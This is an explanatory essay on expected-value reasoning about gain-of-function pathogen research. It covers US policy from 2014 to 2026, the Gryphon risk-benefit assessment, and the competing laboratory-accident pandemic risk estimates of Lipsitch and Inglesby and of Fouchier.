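# Expected-Value Reasoning About Gain-of-Function Research: Weighing Pandemic Accidents Against Future Benefits

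## What gain-of-function research is and how expected value applies to it

Gain-of-function research is experimental work that gives an organism a new property or strengthens one it already has. The term comes from genetics, where biologists also run loss-of-function experiments, which weaken or remove an ability. Mutations in nature do both all the time. In public debate, "gain-of-function" usually means only experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous to people. Those experiments may teach us something that helps the world withstand a pandemic, but there is a small chance that one of them starts a pandemic. A standard way to compare the benefit and the risk on one scale is expected value, the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

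Most gain-of-function research falls outside that argument. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the US government. Its *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) described gain- and loss-of-function experiments as the foundation of microbial genetics and found that the vast majority of gain-of-function studies raise no significant safety or security concern. Some have nothing to do with disease. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) warned that a loosely worded ban could disrupt work on bioenergy and on cleaning up pollution.

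A pandemic can start in a laboratory only if the laboratory holds a live agent that infects people, passes between them and makes many of them seriously ill. A microbe that breaks down spilled oil does none of this. A single viral gene cannot reproduce, and a computer model contains nothing that could escape. In its answers to common questions about a 2014 funding pause, the U.S. Government (2014) said the pause covered neither. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, at first identified only 18 projects that might fall under the pause, and expected the number to change as it talked to the scientists.

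### The disputed part

The controversy over gain-of-function research centers on experiments that could produce an *enhanced* potential pandemic pathogen, which is one that results from increasing a pathogen's transmissibility or virulence. The NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) defines a potential pandemic pathogen as one that is both likely to be highly transmissible and capable of wide, uncontrollable spread among humans, and likely to be highly virulent, causing significant illness or death. Common cold viruses don't qualify because they aren't virulent enough, and neither does rabies, which is almost always fatal but doesn't spread widely among humans.

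The definition of gain-of-function research has changed over the years. A 2024 US policy required only "moderate to severe disease", whereas the 2017 wording required high virulence. The 2026 definition combines a list of experimental outcomes with the possibility of serious harm to society. The Congressional Research Service notes that a broad definition catches research that worries nobody, while a narrow one may have little effect, and that researchers can sometimes work around either. The definition also matters for expected-value calculations, because an estimate of the risk from "gain-of-function research" means little unless we know which experiments it includes.

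The controversy took its present form in 2011 and 2012, over two studies of H5N1, a bird influenza virus. People had been catching H5N1 from close contact with birds, and the estimated fatality rate among human cases was about 60 percent, but the virus did not spread easily from person to person. Researchers wanted to learn whether it could evolve that ability in nature. NSABB first recommended that journals print the findings without the detailed methods, then approved revised versions in full, and both papers appeared in 2012. In *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis that NIH commissioned, Selgelid (2016) describes the dispute. Advocates said the results would help health agencies recognise a dangerous strain early and aid vaccine development. Critics doubted those benefits, feared that the viruses might escape, and argued that publication might help someone make a weapon that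 could kill millions or even billions of people. Influenza researchers voluntarily suspended some of this work from January 2012 to February 2013.

### Containment, accidents and misuse

US guidance describes four biosafety levels, each a minimum set of practices, equipment and engineering controls that adds to the level below. The research institution chooses the level for a project in consultation with the lead scientist. The disputed H5N1 work took place at an enhanced form of biosafety level 3 (BSL-3), but some critics wanted it done at BSL-4. Defenders answered that the extra measures, which included vaccinating staff against H5N1, made the laboratory about as safe as a BSL-4 one. Selgelid also records the worry that requiring BSL-4 would be unfair, because it would raise costs and might shut poorer countries out of the research. In 2020, the US register of institutions that handle the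 most dangerous agents listed 190 with BSL-3 laboratories and only 8 with BSL-4.

A biosafety level sets minimum requirements, so two laboratories at the same level can still differ in how well they train people and how they respond when something goes wrong. Charles Haas, an engineer who spoke at the 2014 symposium recorded in the National Academies' *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015), asked whether a risk assessment needs finer distinctions than the levels provide, such as staff competence.

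Containment addresses *biosafety*, the prevention of unintentional exposure and release. *Biosecurity* is the prevention of theft, misuse and intentional release. The cost-benefit question is mainly about accidents. Deliberate misuse is a separate risk, though the two overlap, since a laboratory that loses track of its samples increases both. An accident needs only an error or failed equipment, whereas misuse depends on someone's intentions and abilities, and on information that nobody can take back once it is published. Selgelid suggests that accident risk may also be easier to measure. An estimate that covers only accidents understates the total risk by whatever misuse adds.

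### US policy since 2014

Five decisions by the US government mark the course of the argument:

- On 17 October 2014 the U.S. Government (2014) paused new funding for experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals.
- On 19 December 2017 NIH lifted the pause, because its parent department now had a procedure for reviewing such proposals before paying for them.
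- On 6 May 2024 the White House science office issued the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024), which joined the rules for enhanced pathogens to those for other research open to misuse, and set 6 May 2025 as the date of effect.
- On 5 May 2025, a day before that date, President Trump signed the order published as the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which called for a suspension of federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" and for a new policy within 120 days.
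- On 20 July 2026, some ten months late, the new policy arrived as the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research.

When the policy came out in July 2026, the NIH notice *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept projects that the agency had already flagged on hold until it could issue its own detailed requirements. The main American society of microbiologists objected that the new categories were broad enough to weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota.

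The 2014 pause is the most instructive of the five here because the government used it to attempt the calculation. The government had planned to finish in under a year but needed more than three. A run of safety incidents at federal laboratories prompted the pause. None involved gain-of-function experiments as such, but they made officials less sure that accidents were as rare as they had thought. NIH then paid a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, for a formal assessment of risks and benefits, and the NSABB working group drew on the results.

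### Expected value and the basic formula

An expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A lottery ticket with a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying $500 has an expected value of 50 cents, although no ticket pays that amount. If a gamble is repeated many times, the expected value is the average result. For a gamble that happens once, it is a way of weighting how good or bad each outcome is by how likely it is.

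For a laboratory accident the outcomes form a short chain. Someone in the laboratory either catches the pathogen or does not; a case of this kind is a *laboratory-acquired infection*. If someone does, the infection either fizzles out or spreads widely. If it spreads widely, some number of people die. So:

**expected deaths = chance of an infection × chance that it spreads widely × deaths if it does**

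The second factor is the chance of wide spread *given* that an infection has happened, and the third is the average number of deaths *given* wide spread. Multiplying the factors is valid only if they are defined this way. The second depends largely on transmissibility and the third on virulence, which are the two conditions in the definition of a potential pandemic pathogen. Most gain-of-function research drops out of the calculation because if either factor is close to zero, the product is too, even if the laboratory is careless.

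The numbers in this example are invented to make the multiplication easy, and do not come from the published accident estimates, which disagree with one another. Suppose the chance of an infection is 1 in 1,000 per *laboratory-year*, meaning one laboratory working for one year. Suppose also that 1 in 20 such infections would spread widely, and that each resulting pandemic would kill 2 million people.

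| Outcome in one laboratory-year | Probability | Deaths | Probability × deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No infection | 0.999 | 0 | 0 |
| One infection, no wide spread | 0.00095 | 1 (the worker, at worst) | 0.00095 |
| Infection and wide spread | 0.00005 | 2,000,000 | 100 |

The expected toll is 100 deaths per laboratory-year, almost all of it from the last row. The formula can therefore omit the middle row, even though a sick laboratory worker is by far the more likely harm.

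The figure of 100 deaths a year is an average that no actual year would match. In 19,999 years out of 20,000 the laboratory causes no pandemic, and in the remaining one it causes a catastrophe. Ten such laboratories working for ten years have an expected toll of 10,000 deaths, yet about a 99.5 percent chance of finishing without a pandemic. A decade without a pandemic is therefore the likely result whether the invented figures are right or the true risk is a hundred times smaller. Gavin Huntley-Fenner, a specialist in human error, made a related point at the symposium that the National Academies recorded. He said that when rare accidents don't occur, people take it as a sign that things are going well, but they may only be watching the wrong indicators.

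The expected toll is a product, so an error in any one input changes it by the same factor. If the chance of wide spread is 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 20, the expected toll falls from 100 to 10. If the chance of infection is also ten times lower, it falls to 1. Two people who differ by a factor of ten on each of these inputs can therefore disagree a hundredfold about the toll, even if both do the arithmetic correctly.

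The formula involves choices as well as estimates. It counts every death equally, and it treats a 1 in 20,000 chance of 2 million deaths as being as bad as 100 certain deaths. Baruch Fischhoff, who studies how people make decisions about risk, told the same symposium that even a plain measure such as risk of death contains value judgments. An analyst might count years of life lost, which gives more weight to a young person's death, or might consider whether the people who died had accepted the risk. Fischhoff and Haas both held that such choices belong to policy makers.

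### Why the two sides are hard to compare

An expected-value calculation must also include the research's benefits. Fischhoff observed that the hoped-for benefits are themselves reductions in risk, so in principle the same methods can estimate both. In the invented case, ten laboratories working for ten years cause 10,000 expected deaths. Suppose natural pandemics would otherwise kill 10 million people while the findings stay useful. On deaths alone, the research breaks even if it reduces that toll by 0.1 percent.

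It is hard to think of an observation that would show whether gain-of-function research reduces a pandemic's toll enough to justify the risk, because each pandemic happens only once and we can't see how it would have gone without the research. Yet the conclusion depends on the size of that reduction. If the research would cut the toll by 0.01 percent, the programme's expected harm is ten times its expected benefit, but if it would cut the toll by 1 percent, the benefit far exceeds the harm.

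The risk is a rare, large event that can be described fairly well, including what would have to happen, in what order, and roughly how soon the harm would follow. Its probability is much less well understood. According to the Congressional Research Service, no single repository collects reports of laboratory incidents in the United States, and some reports never leave the institution where the incident happened. Accident probabilities have been hard to estimate in other fields too. The National Academies summary describes a 1975 study of accidents at American nuclear power plants. Reviewers of that study could not say whether its probability for a core melt was too high or too low, and were certain only that it had understated its own uncertainty.

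The benefits of gain-of-function research are diffuse, delayed and hard to specify. A finding about how a virus might evolve saves lives only if surveillance teams or vaccine developers act on it, if that virus or a close relative later threatens people, and if nobody would have learned the same thing in time by another route. These conditions depend on people and events outside the laboratory, often years later, and nobody can identify in advance who will benefit. Some researchers conclude that a risk-benefit assessment is unlikely to be reliable; others reply that various fields routinely make such assessments with incomplete data. The second group has the stronger argument, because a government weighs the risks and benefits, at least implicitly, whenever it decides whether to fund the work. But there is a persistent danger that an assessment will quantify the risks, which fit a formula,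 and describe the benefits only in words.

When the U.S. Government announced the pause in 2014, it described the "presumptive" benefits as earlier awareness of dangerous pathogens emerging in nature and medical products developed before they are needed. It added that gain-of-function experiments would ultimately have to be compared with potentially safer approaches, which is a harder test than comparing them with no research.

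## Choosing what to compare the research with

A risky experiment can look worthwhile compared with doing no research, but not compared with a safer experiment that would save nearly as many lives. The result also depends on how much research the analyst judges at once and on whose gains and losses count. The formula for expected deaths doesn't determine these choices, so two people who agree on every probability can still disagree about whether the work should go ahead.

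### One experiment or the whole field

Expected deaths from accidents grow roughly in proportion to the number of laboratories and the years they work. The benefits probably don't grow at the same rate, so it matters whether the comparison covers a single experiment or a whole programme. A second laboratory that repeats the first one's work roughly doubles the chance of an accident but adds much less knowledge. But a single experiment may be worth little until others build on it. So a programme can fail an expected-value test that its first experiment passes, and the reverse can also happen.

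Judging one project at a time also leaves out the work that the project inspires. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, expected the prestige of these experiments to attract laboratories around the world, including less experienced ones. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report*, quotes an estimate by Gryphon, the firm that NIH hired, that between one and 70 new research groups may take up a new discovery in virology within 10 to 15 years. If one approval leads five other laboratories to start equally risky work, an analysis of the approved project alone covers only a sixth of the added risk.

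All gain-of-function research worldwide is too large a unit of analysis for most decisions, because no single funder controls it. If an American agency turns down a project and a laboratory abroad does the same experiment anyway, the refusal removes little of the risk. The most sensible unit is the project plus any other work it would prompt or displace, because that is what the decision changes.

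NSABB preferred to judge individual projects, since the risks and benefits depend on scientific details that a general description leaves out. But it treated a series of experiments as one if together they would produce a pathogen of concern, so that a researcher could not avoid review by splitting the work into harmless-looking steps. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted a general assessment of the whole class of experiments, then a quantitative one for each experiment.

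### Whose gains and losses count

The United States has about 4 percent of the world's population, so if a pandemic killed people at the same rate everywhere, an American agency that counted only American lives would count about 4 of every 100 expected deaths. It would also leave out the foreigners whom the research might save, but the two omissions cancel out only if the benefits reach as far as the risk does. They may not, because a pandemic virus can spread to poor countries that lack the money, factories and clinics needed to make and deliver a vaccine.

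For example, Rocco Casagrande, who led Gryphon's assessment, reported in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (2016) that drug resistance in an influenza strain would make an outbreak worse only in wealthy countries with large drug stockpiles. People elsewhere have few of these drugs, so by the same reasoning they would gain little from research that keeps the drugs working.

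NSABB held that a fair distribution of risks and benefits has to be judged globally. It also adjusted its definition of worrying research to reflect that not every country can deploy public health countermeasures, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB finalizes GOF guidance; White House to weigh in*. Leaving out effects on other countries requires an argument beyond expected-value reasoning, for instance that a government owes more to its own citizens.

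Lipsitch and Inglesby counted only deaths in their risk estimate, but noted that a laboratory pandemic would also cause non-fatal illness, economic damage, lost schooling and a loss of trust in science. An analyst who counts these harms as risks should also count the illness and economic damage that the research might prevent as benefits.

### The portfolio argument

Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Inglesby, who worked at a center for health security, wrote their article in support of the 2014 funding pause. Their main point about benefits was that the alternative to a risky experiment is other work, not nothing. Money and researchers' time are limited, so each project has an *opportunity cost*, the value of the best other use of the same resources. Scientists and funders already think this way when they pick a few proposals out of many.

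Lipsitch and Inglesby therefore compared two portfolios with the same budget. One includes the risky work. The other spends that money on safer virology, disease surveillance, vaccines or treatments. If the portfolio with the risky work offers no greater benefit, the analysis can stop there, because there is no reason to accept any extra risk. If it does offer more, the analyst sets the extra benefit against the extra risk. The risky work is worth including only if:

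**benefits with it − benefits without it > risks with it − risks without it**

To see how this can change the answer, suppose that a risky project would on average save 5,000 lives and cause 4,000 deaths. Compared with doing nothing, it comes out 1,000 lives ahead. Now suppose that spending the same money on surveillance would save 3,000 lives and cause no deaths. The risky project then saves only 2,000 more people than surveillance would, at a cost of 4,000 more deaths, so it fails. (These numbers are invented too.)

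The same comparison applies to unforeseen benefits, which defenders of basic research often mention, with good reason. Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that the risky experiments might lead to benefits that nobody can envision today, but so might the experiments that would replace them. Unforeseen benefits therefore favour the risky work only if it is more likely to produce them than the alternatives are. Lipsitch and Inglesby found it hard to imagine how anyone could show that about benefits that are by definition unanticipated. That may be a little too strong, because a record of some methods yielding more unexpected benefits than others would be evidence, even if nobody could name the next one, though defenders of the risky work would have to produce that record.

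Money doesn't always move to the best alternative, which weakens the argument. A legislature that cancels a virology grant may spend the savings on something unrelated to health. An agency that controls its whole budget should compare the research with the best alternative, because it could choose to fund that instead. But a reviewer who can only accept or reject one proposal should compare it with whatever would replace it. This can reduce the opportunity cost, but it doesn't change the accident risk.

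The portfolio argument doesn't rule out all gain-of-function research. Lipsitch and Inglesby thought the balance of risks and benefits was clearly unfavourable for experiments to make bird influenza more transmissible, because they estimated the risk to be exceptionally high. They expected that the balance might be favourable for some of the other paused work.

### When only one method can answer the question

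Defenders of the research reply that some questions cannot be answered more safely. Other experiments may suggest that a virus could gain the ability to spread between people, but defenders argue that only a gain-of-function experiment can show it. Lipsitch and Inglesby largely conceded this for the H5N1 studies, because definitively proving that the virus could become transmissible between ferrets required making a transmissible version. But they doubted that the proof had changed how governments prepared for a pandemic.

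So the dispute is mostly about whether answers that only gain-of-function experiments can provide lead to benefits that other research can't. Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, points out that advocates usually defend the experiments as a means to better vaccines, drugs or surveillance. If that is why the work matters, then an experiment that answers a different question but leads to an equally good vaccine is a valid comparison. Knowledge also has some value for its own sake, but so does the knowledge from the other experiment.

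NSABB recommended a narrower rule, under which the riskiest projects would be funded only if no feasible, equally effective and less risky method could address "the same scientific question". The 2017 US policy kept that test almost unchanged. Evans objects that nearly every proposal would pass. In the life sciences, changing the method usually changes the question at least slightly, so a safer experiment rarely addresses exactly the same one. NSABB's explanation of the rule also mentions methods that give "the same or very similar information", which is looser, but someone still has to decide what counts as similar. An experiment on one strain can give an exact result about that strain, while a comparison of many natural strains gives a less exact result that applies more widely. How well either can replace the other depends on what public health agencies want the information for.

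Evans would compare a proposal with any experiment that serves the same aims, and uses a calculation to show why. One experiment has a 90 percent chance of producing a vaccine that saves 10 million people, and a 0.01 percent chance of starting a pandemic that kills 1 billion. Its expected benefit is 9 million lives and its expected harm is 100,000, for a net benefit of 8.9 million. A second experiment has the same probabilities, but would save 9.9 million people if it succeeded and kill 10 million if it went wrong. Its expected benefit is 8.91 million lives and its expected harm is 1,000, for a net benefit of 8.909 million. The second experiment is better by 9,000 lives (Evans gives the difference as about 9,090), yet the first would still pass under a rule that requires only that benefits exceed risks.

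The example also shows that such a ranking can be fragile. If the safer experiment's chance of success were 89.9 percent instead of 90, the riskier one would rank higher, and nobody can estimate the chance of a future vaccine to a tenth of a percentage point. When the expected benefits are this much larger than the expected risks, the choice between two experiments depends mainly on which is more likely to work.

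Some scientists would object that they should be free to choose their own questions. Evans answers that funders and the rules protecting research participants already restrict that choice. NSABB valued scientific freedom but understood it as freedom from unnecessary interference, not a right to public money for a particular project.

The claim to uniqueness seems sound in some cases. Evans's example is research to develop laboratory animals in which scientists could study MERS, a severe coronavirus disease. The US government let that work continue soon after the 2014 pause began.

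### The Gryphon assessment

Gryphon Scientific made the fullest official attempt at the comparison. NIH awarded the firm a $1.1 million contract in March 2015, and its 1,001-page draft came out that December, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. The eight-month study covered influenza viruses and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. Gryphon's staff reviewed the published arguments on both sides and interviewed 86 people. *Additional Interview Data* (Meyer and Casagrande, 2016) describes them as researchers at all career stages and representatives of government and industry.

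Gryphon analyzed accidents quantitatively. It estimated how often an infection might occur outside containment using fault trees, which are diagrams of the combinations of human error and equipment failure that could cause such an infection. It used a second model to simulate the first few chains of infection and estimate how often an outbreak would escape local control, and a third to estimate the global toll if it did. Where Gryphon was unsure of an input, it ran the calculation many times with different plausible values.

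Very little data existed on how often people make mistakes in biology laboratories, so Gryphon borrowed error rates from other industries. It did not trust the result enough to give a rigorous absolute risk. Instead it compared each modified strain with an unmodified one. If the chance that a worker catches the two strains is the same, that unknown chance cancels out, leaving:

**relative risk = ratio of the chances of wide spread × ratio of the deaths if it happens**

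In a second presentation under the same title, given in February, Casagrande (2016) worked through an example. One modified seasonal influenza strain would be two to three times as likely as the original to escape local control and could kill ten times as many people worldwide, so its relative risk is about 20 to 30. This estimate was uncertain because nobody knows whether an epidemic from a laboratory would add to influenza's usual yearly toll or partly replace it.

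Gryphon also compared the chance of a laboratory-acquired infection for different unmodified viruses, each at the containment level where laboratories usually handle it. The ranges in this table come from Casagrande's January presentation.

| Virus | Containment | Chance of infection relative to seasonal influenza |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal influenza | BSL-2 | 1 (by definition) |
| Avian influenza | BSL-3 | 0.43 (0.21–0.90), mostly infections of wild birds |
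| Pandemic influenza | BSL-3 | 0.10 (0.07–0.15) |
| SARS coronavirus | BSL-3 | 0.03 (0.02–0.04) |
| MERS coronavirus | BSL-3 | 0.01 (0.006–0.02) |

Most modifications made little difference to the chance of infection but affected what happened afterward, through wider spread or more deaths. In NSABB's reading, only some modifications raised the overall risk substantially, by a factor of five to ten or more, and a twofold difference was probably within the margin of error. Greater transmissibility was among the most serious changes for several of the viruses, and greater virulence was for some. Casagrande concluded that an influenza strain as transmissible as a pandemic one, with a fatality rate of 5 percent or more, would pose a greater pandemic risk than any natural strain yet identified.

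A relative risk leaves out how large the original risk was, so a thirtyfold increase over a negligible risk may matter less than a small increase over a serious one. The choice of baseline can also change the findings. Gryphon's January summary used the 1918 influenza virus as its benchmark for pandemic strains. The US government allowed research on that virus, so Casagrande treated its risk as the most the government would accept. Compared with such a dangerous virus, modified pandemic strains looked only slightly worse. He then accounted for the partial immunity many people have to the 1918 virus because a related one spread in 2009. This lowered the baseline, and in February he listed greater transmissibility as a serious added risk for pandemic strains as well.

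Casagrande thought no choice of strain could solve the problem. He said a relative risk can help a laboratory decide whether it needs stronger precautions, but it can't establish whether the research is worth doing. He also asked whether it made sense to stop funding work on modified strains while still funding work on natural ones that posed a greater pandemic risk. In terms of expected value it doesn't, unless the work on natural strains has correspondingly larger benefits. A virus that survives only in freezers can start a pandemic from a laboratory, just as a new one can.

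This matters for the portfolio argument because many alternatives to gain-of-function research use unmodified viruses. Computer models carry no accident risk, and experiments on isolated viral components carry at most a chemical hazard. But work on a live natural strain needs its own risk estimate before anyone calls it the safer option.

In its misuse analysis, Gryphon could model what might follow a deliberate infection, but not how likely someone was to cause one. Instead, it calculated that a covert infection of a member of the public would have to happen only once every 50 to 200 years to match the risk from accidents. Casagrande took this as a reason to give security as much attention as safety.

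Gryphon assessed the benefits qualitatively, asking which scientific and public health goals the research could serve and whether other methods could serve them too. By Evans's count, gain-of-function work was uniquely useful for 9 of the 24 influenza goals and 3 of the 13 coronavirus goals. This gives both sides some support, since safer methods could replace the risky ones for most goals but not all. But the count doesn't measure how much each goal is worth, and Gryphon did not estimate how likely any benefit was or how many lives it might save.

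### Klotz's criticism

Lynn Klotz, a science fellow at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, objected to how Gryphon presented the accident risk. The firm knew of no infections acquired over 20 years in about 100 laboratories, most of which studied seasonal influenza. It assumed that three had gone unnoticed and estimated that these laboratories might start a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years. Klotz argued that such "return periods" make a danger seem remote and leave out how many people would die.

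To put the deaths back in, he used mostly Gryphon's own numbers to estimate the risk from a bird influenza virus that could spread through the air between mammals:

- Three infections in 2,000 laboratory-years is 0.0015 per laboratory-year. He multiplied this by 0.03, the relative figure for a SARS laboratory, on the assumption that the work would be equally careful. That gives 0.000045.
- He multiplied again by 0.004, Gryphon's estimate of the chance that an infection with seasonal influenza leads to a pandemic. The result is about 1 in 5.6 million per laboratory-year.
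- For the death toll he assumed that the virus would infect a quarter of the world's population and kill 5 percent of those infected, or roughly 90 million people.

The expected toll is 16.4 deaths per laboratory-year, or 1,640 for ten laboratories working for ten years. The return period for those ten-year programmes would be more than 55,000 years, which sounds safe. Klotz added that no ethics board would approve a study that it expected to kill 16.4 volunteers each year.

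Klotz thought the true figure might be 50 times higher, or about 820 deaths. Gryphon got its 0.004 by multiplying a 2 percent chance that an infection causes a local outbreak by a 20 percent chance that the outbreak becomes a pandemic. Klotz considered the local step unnecessary, because one infected researcher can start a pandemic directly. This argument is less convincing than his point about return periods, because any pandemic that begins with one worker has to spread through the first few people, and monitoring and isolating laboratory staff can stop it there. Gryphon's 2 percent may be too low, but removing the step would be justified only if these precautions achieved nothing.

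The figure of 16.4 combines inputs from seasonal influenza and SARS with a fatality rate that Klotz chose, so it is better as an illustration than as an estimate. Klotz also did not subtract any benefits before comparing it with a limit on acceptable harm, although he did argue that safer methods could be used to study the same biology. Even so, he showed that a reader could derive an alarming number from an assessment that sounded reassuring about the risk.

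### What the advisory board concluded

NSABB praised Gryphon's work as comprehensive and objective, but decided that the risks and benefits of a proposed project could not be compared directly, because Gryphon had expressed the risks in relative terms and had not assigned probabilities to the benefits. Gryphon had also examined the benefits of alternative methods more thoroughly than their risks.

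The board therefore gave no overall verdict on gain-of-function research. It found that some studies should not go ahead because their benefits could not justify their risks. It recommended a special review before funding for the small subset of studies that could produce a pandemic pathogen. These projects would have to satisfy eight principles, including that the potential benefits justify the risks and the "same scientific question" test that Evans later criticised. NSABB also suggested that the government consider a system for collecting data on laboratory accidents. Gryphon had been unable to estimate absolute risk without such data. The full board approved the recommendations unanimously on 24 May 2016, with minor edits.

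This left reviewers with the comparison that Gryphon had been unable to make for the whole field, and they had to make it one project at a time. Outsiders can't easily check how they do it. GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, found that the health department does not always share key information about its risk reviews with the public.

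## Estimating the chance that an accident starts a pandemic

In December 2014 and January 2015, two papers published very different estimates of the chance that a laboratory studying transmissible bird influenza starts a pandemic in a year of work. One estimate is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the other is less than 1 in 33 billion. Both are calculated by multiplying the first two factors of the formula for expected deaths, the chance of an infection and the chance that it spreads widely, and both are based on the same American accident reports. Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about how well safety measures work.

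### From accident reports to a pandemic risk

The higher estimate comes from Lipsitch and Inglesby's article supporting the 2014 funding pause. They took an infection rate from US reports on "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the government regulates most closely. From 2004 to 2010, BSL-3 laboratories reported four infections over about 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2 percent per laboratory-year.

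They took another rate from the BSL-3 laboratories of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of NIH. Workers there caught three infections in 634,500 hours between 1982 and 2003. At 2,000 hours per full-time year, that is about 317 worker-years, so the rate is about 1 percent per worker-year.

For the chance that an infected worker sets off wide spread, one simulation suggested 10 to 20 percent, and simpler models gave anything from 5 to 60 percent. Lipsitch and Inglesby used the wider range:

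- 0.2% × 5–60% = roughly 0.01–0.1% per laboratory-year, or 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000
- 1% × 5–60% = roughly 0.05–0.6% per worker-year, or 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 170

These results are further apart than they look, because a laboratory usually has more than one worker. About 34 people per laboratory had access to select agents, so four infections in seven years is 4 per 70,000 person-years. The NIAID rate is about 165 times higher. This is partly because many people with access spend little time in the laboratory, whereas NIAID counted hours of actual work, but nobody knows how much of the gap this explains. The infection counts are also tiny, so the rates are uncertain. Four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.5 percent per laboratory per year.

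Lipsitch and Inglesby called the calculation illustrative and listed ways it could be wrong. It may overstate the risk because most of this work takes place in enhanced BSL-3 laboratories, because vaccines and drugs may protect the staff, and because a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. It may understate the risk because it counts only the four infections at BSL-3 laboratories but divides them by 2,044 laboratory-years that include BSL-2 and BSL-4 laboratories, and because laboratories in some other countries follow looser rules than American ones.

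In The Scientist's *Dude, Where's My SARS?*, Robbin Weyant, who helped compile the accident reports, called the record "a success story", since about 10,000 people a year worked in these laboratories and only 1.6 a year caught an infection. He was right about workplace safety, but a risk that is low for each worker may still be too high for everyone else if a single infection could start a pandemic.

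### Fouchier's reply

Ron Fouchier led one of the two disputed H5N1 studies, at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), he objected that historical averages do not reflect the precautions in his laboratory, and pointed out that none of the infections in the American reports involved a virus. He therefore started with a rate of less than 1 per 70,000 person-years and reduced it step by step.

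| Step | Reduction | Figure after this step |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of infection, per person-year** | | less than 1 in 70,000 |
| Airtight cabinets, protective equipment, training, work in pairs | 10-fold | 1 in 700,000 |
| Vaccination, 65% effective | 2.9-fold | 1 in 2 million |
| Antiviral drugs after a suspected exposure, 80% effective | 5-fold | 1 in 10 million |
| **Chance of onward spread from an infected worker** | | 5–60% |
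| Vaccinated and treated workers give off less virus | 100-fold | 0.05–0.6% |
| Quarantine cuts about 100 contacts to one or none | 100-fold | 0.0005–0.006% |
| The virus spreads less well in people than a pandemic strain | 2-fold | 0.00025–0.003% |

Ten people had access to the facility, so Fouchier expected less than one infection in a million years. Multiplying by the chance of onward spread gives at most one infection with onward spread in 33 billion years. He called this risk negligible, given that the Earth is about 5 billion years old.

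Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is roughly 3 million to 33 million times higher than Fouchier's estimate. Without rounding, the top of their range is about 40 million times the top of his, and this gap is the product of three factors. A factor of about 14 comes from how Fouchier read the accident reports. He replaced four infections with fewer than one, and he counted 10 people where the average laboratory had 34. The three protections against infection contribute a factor of about 140, and the three reductions in spread contribute a factor of 20,000.

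Three of Fouchier's reductions, the 10 and the two 100s, are round numbers that together lower the estimate by a factor of 100,000. Without them, his other figures would imply an infection with onward spread about once in 330,000 years, rather than once in about 33 billion. That risk would still be much lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate.

### Do the reductions hold up?

In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby called the factor of 10 for the facility arbitrary. Fouchier himself had said he was assuming it because nobody had measured the effect. They agreed that enhanced laboratories deserve some credit, but wanted impartial assessors to decide how much. They also found no data to support the factor of 100 for quarantine. They used clinical studies to replace his factor for how much less virus a treated worker gives off.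 A drug that makes patients 80 percent less infectious gives a factor of 5, and adding a vaccine that makes them 40 percent less infectious would raise it to about 8.

Fouchier may also have counted some protections twice. Many of the laboratories behind the 0.2 percent figure already vaccinated their staff and treated them promptly after an accident, so their recorded infections occurred despite those protections. Subtracting the benefit of vaccines and drugs again understates the risk. The size of this error depends on the pathogen, because nothing is counted twice if no vaccine or treatment was in use.

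Dangerous material can also leave the laboratory by mistake. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2014, staff moved samples they believed were harmless out of high containment. One was supposed to contain only dead anthrax bacteria, another was supposed to contain only inactivated Ebola virus, and the third contained bird influenza that nobody knew was there. Airtight cabinets and vaccinated staff in Rotterdam would not protect people in another building who open the wrong tube. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) includes an H2N2 influenza virus that was sent to thousands of laboratories in test kits in 2004 and 2005, though nobody is known to have caught it.

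The most damaging objection, I think most readers will agree once they see the arithmetic, concerns exposures that nobody notices.

Drugs and quarantine work only if someone notices the accident. Suppose they cut the risk from noticed exposures 500-fold, as Fouchier's figures imply, but one exposure in 20 goes unnoticed. The unnoticed exposures keep their full risk, so the two measures reduce the total risk only about 19-fold, and even perfect drugs and quarantine could not reduce it more than 20-fold.

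Canadian data suggest that unnoticed exposures are a problem. Canada requires licensed facilities to report exposures, and *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* (Tran, Abalos and colleagues, 2026) analyses reports from 2016 to 2024 on 1,058 exposed people. Of these, 36 became infected, 11 of them by an unknown route. Only a third of the infected people had consulted occupational health staff within a week, compared with 62 percent of those who stayed well. Most of these people worked in hospitals, often with bacteria, so the percentages may not carry over to an influenza laboratory with constant monitoring. But we would expect this pattern if infections come disproportionately from accidents that people miss.

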